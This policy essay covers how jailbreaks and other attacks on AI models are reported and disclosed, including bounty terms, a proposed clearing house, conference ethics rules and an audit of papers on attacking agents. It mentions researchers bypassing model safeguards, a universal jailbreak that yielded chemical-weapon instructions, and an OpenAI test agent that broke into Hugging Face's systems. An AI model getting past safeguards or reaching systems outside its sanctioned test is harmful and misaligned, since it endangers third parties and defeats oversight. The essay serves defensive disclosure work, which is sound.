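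Companies and researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed. Google excludes them from its reward programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 episode supports them, since Anthropic trained a filter against the reported technique in under three weeks. But *Policy Pulse* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had privileged access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, often needed only hours to develop universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks. Developers can usually fix a jailbreak they have been shown, but they cannot yet prevent jailbreaks in general. Google's argument is only a reason not to promise general prevention.

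A tool that finds attacks poses a different problem, because the tool is not a flaw in anyone's product. Suppose a team's program finds 200 jailbreaks for each of five companies' models. The team can report all 1,000, and the companies can block them. When the embargo ends, the team publishes the program, and its users find 1,000 more. The team disclosed everything the program found, as the rules require, but that reduces what the program can find next only if the companies used the reports to strengthen their models more broadly.

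Automated discovery strains the rules even for ordinary software. Anthropic (2026) states that by 2 November 2026 it had reported 5,087 flaws that its models found in 680 open-source projects. To its knowledge, the maintainers had repaired 629, or about one in eight. The true share is probably higher, since many of the reports may have been recent and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Still, if most flaws remain unrepaired when a short disclosure deadline expires, publishing the details would reveal flaws that attackers can still use.

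Anthropic tries to send reports no faster than maintainers can handle them. This probably prevents worse outcomes, but it means that some maintainers do not yet know about flaws Anthropic has already found. An attacker with a similar model could find and exploit those flaws in the meantime.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the available routes in August 2026. Both have tried them. Barton-Cooper works for MATS, a research training programme, and Gleave heads FAR.AI. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for jailbreaks. The terms differ a great deal, even within Anthropic:

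| Route | What it covers | What the researcher may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks that unlock detailed help with biological threats | Nothing about the jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the repair |
| OpenAI's jailbreak bounty | Jailbreaks that unlock help with biological and similar weapons | Nothing about the prompts, answers or findings without the company's consent |
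| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that unlock help with hacking | The finding, once both sides have agreed on timing |
| Anthropic's ordinary security bounty | Flaws in the company's software and services | The finding, once the company confirms the timing in writing |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the strictest terms. Researchers apply to join, sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive a set of harmful biological questions to test. The company pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak and scores each one at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need the company's agreement to describe a jailbreak, even a repaired one.

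Some of this secrecy is justified. Answers about biological weapons remain dangerous after the company has repaired the model that gave them, and a prompt that no longer works on Claude may still work on another model. But neither reason justifies forbidding a researcher to say that a universal jailbreak existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would limit the agreements to the full prompts and harmful answers, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable period. Researchers would also be free to warn governments and other affected developers, which the current agreements do not clearly allow.

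A researcher who agrees to terms without a deadline gives up the only means of pressing the company to act. This arrangement is much closer to the secrecy software makers originally wanted than to the compromise that replaced it. Some capable people may stay away as a result, and may publish on social media instead.

Anthropic's cyber programme is far more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and may also report it to other companies, though Anthropic does not pay for submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic set the programme up after the US government had forced Fable 5 offline. That is plausible, but the difference in subject may also have mattered, because a company can publish a hacking jailbreak it has fixed with less fear that the model's answers will help someone kill thousands of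 people. Anthropic also had a precedent, since it already offered similar freedom to researchers who find ordinary flaws in its services.

Developers also judge the reports they receive. Gleave's organisation has personal contacts at most of the companies, yet he and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute how serious its findings are, set their own timetables and do not promise to act. A company that advertises a model's resistance to jailbreaks has an incentive to underrate a successful one. Makers of ordinary software have the same incentive, but researchers can publish flaws in ordinary software after the deadline and let others judge. A public rubric would help, and Anthropic's July draft of a severity scale is a start where hacking is concerned. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want an independent expert to hear appeals.

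Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have. Google has done so since at least 2023. Under its published criteria, it accepted reports of prompt injections that secretly change a victim's account, but not of jailbreaks that produce forbidden content in the user's own session (Google, 2023). This distinction makes sense in ordinary security, where a flaw matters because it lets one person into another's account, but it fits jailbreaks badly. A user who obtains instructions for a weapon has not broken into anything belonging to another user, but the eventual victim may never have used the product.

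It is also hard to tell which attacks a bug bounty programme covers. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the company's 2025 programme excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks, while Longpre and colleagues found that it accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. If a trade publication and a team of specialists read the rules so differently, an ordinary researcher may well give up trying to follow them.

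Google directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a form for unlawful content. Neither has a place to describe the method behind a jailbreak, and neither guarantees a response. SpaceXAI provides an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed that address evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

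Fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, because a company that acknowledges a danger creates a record that victims could later use in court. Having too few people to answer email would produce the same silence, and one unanswered email is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Researchers also face legal risk. Trying to get harmful answers from a model usually violates its terms of use, and a company's promise not to take legal action against security researchers may not apply if the company says that jailbreaks are not a security matter.

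Since August, some companies have changed how they handle ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI more than quadrupled its typical rewards for medium to critical flaws and added extra pay for good reports. OpenAI says that a reliable demonstration helps its engineers develop a repair. The article mentions no new route for reporting jailbreaks. Google, by contrast, has frozen its bounty programme for open-source software, and *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) connects the freeze with a flood of poorly researched reports written by AI. Any company that opens a public route for reporting jailbreaks should expect the same flood, and will need a quick way to test whether a reported jailbreak works.

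### The proposed clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over much of this work. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, check who was submitting them and grade each report against a common rubric. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and set an embargo. Afterwards the researcher could publish and receive a reward from a fund that developers pay into. The organisation would also publish how many jailbreaks it had received for each model and how long the fixes took.

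Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to send standard reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system released as a demonstration in July 2026, is the first substantial part of such a centre.

A person using FLARE-AI first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the person to the proper authorities and does not accept the material, since possessing it may be a crime. Otherwise the person fills in up to 30 fields, six of which are required. The system then produces a report in a standard format and suggests developers, government agencies and databases that should receive it. The person chooses among them or just downloads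 the report.

One possible recipient is VINCE, the system that CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that specialists in software flaws and AI security review each report. If it deserves action, they arrange disclosure with the developers and with other companies whose products use the same model. They can also give the flaw a public identification number so that companies can check whether they have dealt with it.

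At its release, FLARE-AI could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It can make reports easier to send, but developers take part voluntarily, so it cannot force them to respond. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which improves the chances that those companies will cooperate. They have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

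The impact statement for FLARE-AI is unusually specific about the project's own risks. A central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, someone could abuse the delivery system, and large companies would find it easier to connect to it than small ones. To reduce the first risk, FLARE-AI does not keep the reports. A full clearing house would have to keep each report until its embargo ended, and would need the kind of security that CERT/CC has had to maintain for decades.

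Funding a clearing house for jailbreaks could also be a problem. If developers paid for the rewards, they could threaten to leave over high grades. Government money would bring a different kind of pressure. In June 2026 a US executive order told the Treasury to set up a clearing house for software flaws in critical infrastructure within 30 days. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes, warned that it could become something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee", as quoted in *Policy Pulse*. She thought that AI already finds flaws faster than people can act on them, and that the hard part comes after discovery. A clearing house for jailbreaks would be most useful if it helped developers share filters and training data, because forwarding reports alone would not help with the work that follows discovery.

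Some of the most capable jailbreakers belong to no institution. In July 2026 one of the best known, Pliny, decided to withhold a technique. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that anyone in that position ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. By that standard, withholding a dangerous technique is better than posting it. But silence protects people only until someone else finds the same technique, and a developer that never receives the details cannot use that time to prepare a defence. A clearing house would let independent jailbreakers report the details without joining a company's programme or accepting permanent silence.

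### What to keep and what to replace

Private notice, a deadline, credit for the researcher and a neutral coordinator all suit AI as well as they suit software. The rule that needs replacing is the one that ties publication to a repair. For many attacks on AI there is no complete repair, so the embargo should last as long as defenders need for whatever they can usefully do. That differs from case to case:

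| What the researcher has | Who should hear first | What they can do before publication | What to withhold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the program code around an agent | Every maker that shares it | Repair the code and update users | Little or nothing |
| A jailbreak of models that companies host | All the affected developers together | Train filters and share them | Harmful answers, and prompts that still work elsewhere |
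| A weakness in an open-weight model | The maker, and as many companies using the model as possible | Add filters and restrict agents | Ready-made attacks, since old copies remain in use |
| A general form of prompt injection | Companies whose agents could do the most damage | Remove permissions or redesign the agent | Working injections against products that are still exposed |
| A tool that finds attacks | Developers whose models it defeats | Run it, and train against what it finds | Possibly the tool, or its trained attacker |

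The rules need to change most for a tool that discovers attacks. Its makers should let affected developers use it before release, because a list of attacks would soon be out of date. They should also fix the length of this head start in advance, so that no developer can delay publication by responding slowly. When it ends, they should run the tool again on the strengthened models. If the tool now fails, the case for release is much better. If it succeeds as often as before, the head start has achieved little, and the team must again weigh the tool's value to other defenders against the harm it could do.

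This procedure would not help users of old open-weight models, and a small university team may struggle to get replies from five large companies. A clearing house could introduce the team to the companies and confirm that each had received the tool. It could also publish the result of the second test. Readers would then know whether private notice had made the models safer, but would not be given the means to attack them.

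## Do impact statements change what authors do?

Conferences have considerable power over what researchers do because they can reject papers, although they cannot force a team to warn developers before it releases an attack tool. So far, they have mostly used this power to make authors write about harm.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper in 2020 to discuss the work's broader impact, including ethical aspects and future consequences for society. A year later the organisers replaced the requirement with a checklist. Authors must now state whether the paper discusses possible harm to society, and they may answer no or "not applicable". ICML requires a statement at the end of each paper, but its template includes a ready-made sentence for authors who see no consequence worth highlighting.

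Security conferences took longer to write rules. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traced the change at the four leading conferences through 99 calls for papers, 37 review forms and interviews with 20 researchers. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call in 2013, and the other three had followed by 2017. In the late 2000s almost no papers at these conferences used the vocabulary of research ethics, but by 2024 about 22% did.

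In 2021 IEEE S&P, one of the four conferences, accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, a widely used operating system, without the developers' consent. The scandal helped prompt IEEE S&P and USENIX Security to set up research ethics committees the next year. If a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members question its authors and make a recommendation, and the conference's chairs decide. This review can block publication, but it can't prevent a harmful experiment because the experiment is already over.

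### The rules for 2026

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. In the table, "conditional" means a rule covers only some papers or merely encourages authors to comply.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefit and harm | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse | Reporting of flaws to makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
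| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | No rule | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No rule | Required | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| ACM AsiaCCS | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

All six venues reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds, even AsiaCCS, which gives authors only a sentence or two of guidance. None requires every paper to discuss misuse, and none asks how better AI models would change the assessment.

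USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) set out the most demanding rules, for the symposium of August 2026. Authors had one page to identify everyone the work might affect and explain how the experiment, and then the publication, might affect them. They also had to describe the harms they had reduced and those that remained, and to justify the decision to do the research separately from the decision to publish it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if its ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly titled. ACM CCS referred its authors to the same policy.

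USENIX also warned authors not to pick the decision they want and then look for an ethical argument to support it, and not to assume that the analysis in an earlier, similar paper still applies. It added that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish. The warning about earlier papers is especially relevant to attack-discovery tools, which can become more dangerous with each new model.

### USENIX makes the analysis optional

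USENIX first required every author to include a section on ethics for the 2025 symposium, even if they saw no ethical question in their work. Many missed the change, and Hantke and colleagues report that the organisers rejected over 20% of papers in the first of that year's two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. The rejections gave later authors a reason to include one.

The ethics appendix is optional for 2027, although USENIX strongly encourages it. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) gives no explicit reason. The closest it comes is to say that most papers use established methods and should need little ethical analysis, which leaves authors and reviewers more time for work with a new or substantial risk of harm.

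Complaints may also have contributed to making the section optional. One conference chair told Hantke and colleagues that almost everyone the chair had talked to hated the mandatory section, mostly because of rejections over formalities. Six interviewees thought that some kinds of work, such as cryptography, did not need a long discussion of ethics. But one good argument from the same interviews for keeping the section mandatory is that the worst ethical problems tend to occur in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to their work. Those authors are the least likely to write an optional appendix.

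USENIX kept its rule on sharing artefacts, such as code, data and models. Every 2027 submission must include an appendix that explains how to get them or why the authors cannot provide them. USENIX will accept a paper only on condition that its authors make public any artefacts they can. Authors may cite the risk of attacks as a reason to withhold an artefact. In its 2026 rules, USENIX gave exploits for previously unknown flaws as an example, but said it would reject papers that withheld artefacts without a satisfactory reason.

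Researchers who build an attack tool must therefore explain their reasons in writing if they keep it private, but they no longer have to explain why releasing it is acceptable. This probably makes hesitant researchers more likely to release their tools. The effect may be small, because reviewers still judge the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information.

The 2027 rules make withholding easier in one respect. USENIX asks authors to show reviewers, in confidence, even artefacts they will never make public. Reviewers can then check that a withheld tool works, which partly answers the objection that readers have to take such results on trust.

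### What authors of attacking agents write

The audit by Happe and Cito shows what authors did when few of these rules applied. Its 54 papers on attacking agents date from 2023 to 2026, and most of them predate the 2026 rules. Happe and Cito scored eleven items, based on those rules and on the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. Seven of the items applied to every paper and had a simple scale:

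| Item, and what earned full marks | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion of ethics: a separate section | 37% | 31% | 31% |
| Who benefits: at least two groups | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Good and bad effects: an explicit weighing and a decision | 7% | 37% | 56% |
| Dual use: a concrete example | 35% | 22% | 43% |
| Better models: possible harm as well as benefit | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| Safety of the experiment: two independent precautions | 33% | 57% | 9% |
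| Advice to defenders: measures specific to AI attackers | 7% | 24% | 69% |

The other four items were ethics board review, reporting new flaws, reporting bypassed safeguards, and release terms. Only one paper found a new flaw in ordinary software, and its authors reported it to the maker.

All of the papers named someone who would benefit, but only 31% counted attackers among the people the work would affect. Authors usually justified their agents by citing a shortage of professional testers or a wish to make security testing more widely available. Those are real benefits, but criminals could also use a cheap agent in place of a scarce expert.

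Happe and Cito's central finding is that 57% of the papers recognised dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete step against misuse. They counted a step as concrete if the authors reported a flaw or a bypassed safeguard, restricted the tool for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

This definition is strict. If general advice such as keeping software up to date also counts, the share of papers that did something rises to 33%. General advice may often be the right advice, because nearly all of these agents used known attacks that ordinary precautions can stop. In the most generous count they could justify, Happe and Cito treated silence about the code as a deliberate precaution and protecting the laboratory as recognising the danger. On that count, 96% of the papers recognised dual use and 70% acted on it. There is still a gap between recognising dual use and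 acting on it, but its size depends heavily on what counts as each.

### Precautions that protect the experiment

Ninety-one percent of the papers described at least one precaution taken during testing, such as an isolated network or a person who approved the agent's commands. Happe and Cito conclude that precautions commonly protected the experiment rather than the public, because these measures prevent accidents but not later misuse.

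How researchers handled safeguards fits this pattern. In nine papers (17%), researchers bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would carry out attacks, and none of the nine reported telling the model's provider. Three teams contacted a provider about dangerous abilities they had observed, but not about a bypass. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see bypasses as routine. That is plausible, but few providers had a clear route for reporting a jailbreak, so the companies are partly to blame.

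The audit has limits. One author scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with the other. Two AI models then scored them independently, and both authors reviewed every disagreement, which should have caught most mistakes. A larger problem is that a paper contains only what its authors chose to report. A team may have warned a provider privately or argued for weeks about whether to publish, and mentioned neither in the paper. Happe and Cito therefore describe a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct.

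### Did authors who recognised the risk act differently?

The same data offer some evidence on whether thinking about misuse changes behaviour. Of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, 52% gave defenders at least general advice or took a concrete step, compared with 9% of the others. Only 23% took a concrete step, compared with 4% of the others, and that difference could easily be due to chance with so few papers.

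Authors released the code or the agent's instructions for 19 of the 31 papers that recognised dual use, but for only 8 of the 23 that did not. If writing about misuse made authors more cautious about release, we would expect the opposite. The most likely explanation is that authors who planned to release a tool felt obliged to mention its dangers. In that case, the decision to release shaped the statement, which is the order of reasoning that USENIX warned against.

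Before the new rules, peer review did not obviously improve authors' ethical practice either. Happe and Cito compared 35 papers from a database of published work with 19 that had appeared only as preprints. The preprints discussed ethics and misuse about one and a half times as often, and all the papers that restricted access for security reasons were preprints. The preprints also released code or instructions more often, at 68% against 40%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

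Research on language models shows a similar weakness. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024. It checked whether each paper discussed ethics and misuse, and whether its authors had contacted affected companies before publication and shared their code. Reducing harm and disclosing flaws responsibly were not widespread, despite the field's efforts to improve research through peer review.

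Lent and colleagues compare much of this work to "gray hat" hacking, in which people enter others' systems without permission in order to improve security. They suggest that the two fields developed their ethics separately, so language researchers who moved into security did not bring its customs. If so, a rule that only asks for a paragraph on ethics will not help much, because these researchers may never have heard of coordinated disclosure. The sample excludes preprints, so it misses some of the field's most influential attacks.

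Ashurst and colleagues (2022) had already studied the statements that NeurIPS collected in 2020, including how willing authors were to discuss harms alongside benefits. Happe and Cito conclude from that audit, as from their own, that a rule about ethics does not by itself make authors deal with the harm. They expect this to remain true under the 2026 rules, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing harms without preventing any.

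### When the experiment itself does the damage

Protecting an experiment can also protect the public when an agent can reach systems outside the laboratory. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent that was still being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The damage did not depend on publication, so an impact statement that considered only the release of a tool would have missed the danger.

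The precautions in Happe and Cito's audit therefore deserve more credit than the phrase "not the public" suggests, but many look weak. Two thirds of the papers described one precaution or none, so readers can't tell whether anything would have contained the agent if the first barrier had failed. Nine papers reported no ethics review, though they might have needed one. In four of those, the agent reached a dedicated test system over the public internet, where a mistake can affect people who never agreed to take part.

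Happe and Cito recommend that teams consult an ethics board whenever an agent communicates with its target over the public internet, even if the target's owner has consented. A board can make a team stop and think, but USENIX cautions that boards are not expected to understand computer security well. A second barrier, designed by someone who assumes the first will fail, is probably worth more than a board's approval.

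Lent and colleagues describe a study whose design protected outsiders. Singla and colleagues (2023) scanned internet traffic to learn how the war had affected Ukraine's critical infrastructure, and a careless scan could have disrupted essential civilian services. They chose a method that kept traffic flowing, let people opt out, secured any sensitive data and worked with a charity to inform the Ukrainian authorities before publication. They had to make most of these choices before the experiment began, long before researchers normally write an impact statement.

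### Ritual or first step?

Critics see the statements as a formality that authors complete after making every important decision. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed described experiences that support this view. Two junior researchers described copying wording from other papers or having a language model write the section. A senior researcher warned that strict enforcement could encourage minimal effort, much as complicated password rules led people to reuse their passwords. Interviewees also recalled that a service for asking about ethics in advance had closed because few people used it.

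Uneven enforcement makes it easier for authors to treat impact statements as a formality. One interviewee had seen a leading conference accept a paper that another conference had rejected on ethical grounds. Authors who receive contradictory decisions may well conclude that they need better wording or a different conference, and leave the research unchanged.

Defenders of the statements see them as a first step towards better habits. More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. A senior researcher thought the copying was a passing phase that reviewers could correct. Another said researchers could no longer do some questionable studies that were possible 15 years earlier.

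These accounts are encouraging, but people who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care more about it than their colleagues do, and some may have made themselves look better than they were. The change over 15 years also had other causes, including public controversies and the threat of rejection. Hantke and colleagues did not set out to measure whether a statement had led anyone to withhold a tool or warn a developer.

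USENIX made an ethics section mandatory in 2025 and optional in 2027, so someone could test this by counting how often attack researchers warned developers or restricted their tools before, during and after the requirement. A change in 2025 would be hard to attribute to the ethics section, because USENIX also introduced its rule on sharing artefacts that year. A change in 2027 would be easier to attribute, because the artefact rule remains in place.

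Until someone does this, the view that impact statements are a ritual fits the evidence on release better. Requirements have clearly changed what authors write, and some authors say that writing the statements changed how they think, but there is no good evidence that it has changed what they release.

Better questions might change what authors do. Hantke and colleagues would keep the section mandatory but let authors exempt themselves after answering four questions about who is affected, how, what they did to reduce harm, and why they went ahead. A cryptographer, for example, would not have to write a page of filler, but authors who underestimate a danger could exempt themselves too. Happe and Cito would require attack papers to state the conditions of release and give advice to defenders. Their proposal suits attack tools better because authors have to report something they did.

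### A model statement

The following statement is for a hypothetical program that finds prompt injections against AI agents that manage email. All the figures are invented.

> Our program finds hidden instructions that make an email agent forward private messages to a stranger. To measure what attackers could already do in September 2026, we gave a public coding agent all the published attacks we could find and $200 of computing for each of five products. It succeeded in 6% of our test cases, and in 31% with our program and the same budget. The most likely misusers are criminals who want to read many people's email and can run software but could not design this search. State services can probably build something similar. We attacked only accounts that we had created, and a separate filter outside each agent blocked email to all other addresses. We gave the program to the makers of all five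 products and told them that we would publish after 90 days. When we then repeated the test, the program succeeded in 12% of cases. We are publishing our results, the test cases without working attacks, and a general description of the method. Researchers whom our university has checked can use the program on our servers, where the conference's reviewers have tested it. Against the repaired products, a coding agent succeeded in 3% of cases without this paper and 5% with it. The risk is higher for products built on older open-weight models, and we could not find all of their makers. Those makers can protect users by requiring a person to approve any message to a new address. We decided to publish because these companies would otherwise not learn that their filters fail, and we judge that this benefit outweighs the added risk. We would have withheld the description of the method if it had raised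 the success rate above 10%. Better models will make this work more dangerous. With the strongest model we could obtain, the program's success rate against the repaired products rose from 12% to 19%, and the rate for a coding agent with only this paper rose from 5% to 8%. We will repeat both tests every six months and publish the results. We cannot withdraw the paper, but we will close access to the program if we can no longer supervise its use.

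The most useful figures are the 3% and 5%, because they separate the effect of publishing the paper from the effect of releasing the program. Comparing only 6% with 31% would have overstated the danger of the paper. A reader can still object that 10% is an arbitrary limit, or that the team's own test cases may be easier or harder than real inboxes. Both objections concern particular numbers, which another team with access to the program could check.

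The statement fits on the single page that USENIX allowed in 2026, but no team could write it truthfully the night before a deadline, because the makers needed 90 days with the program and the second barrier had to be in place before the first attack. A conference that wants statements to change what authors do would have to announce such questions early enough for authors to plan their experiments around them.
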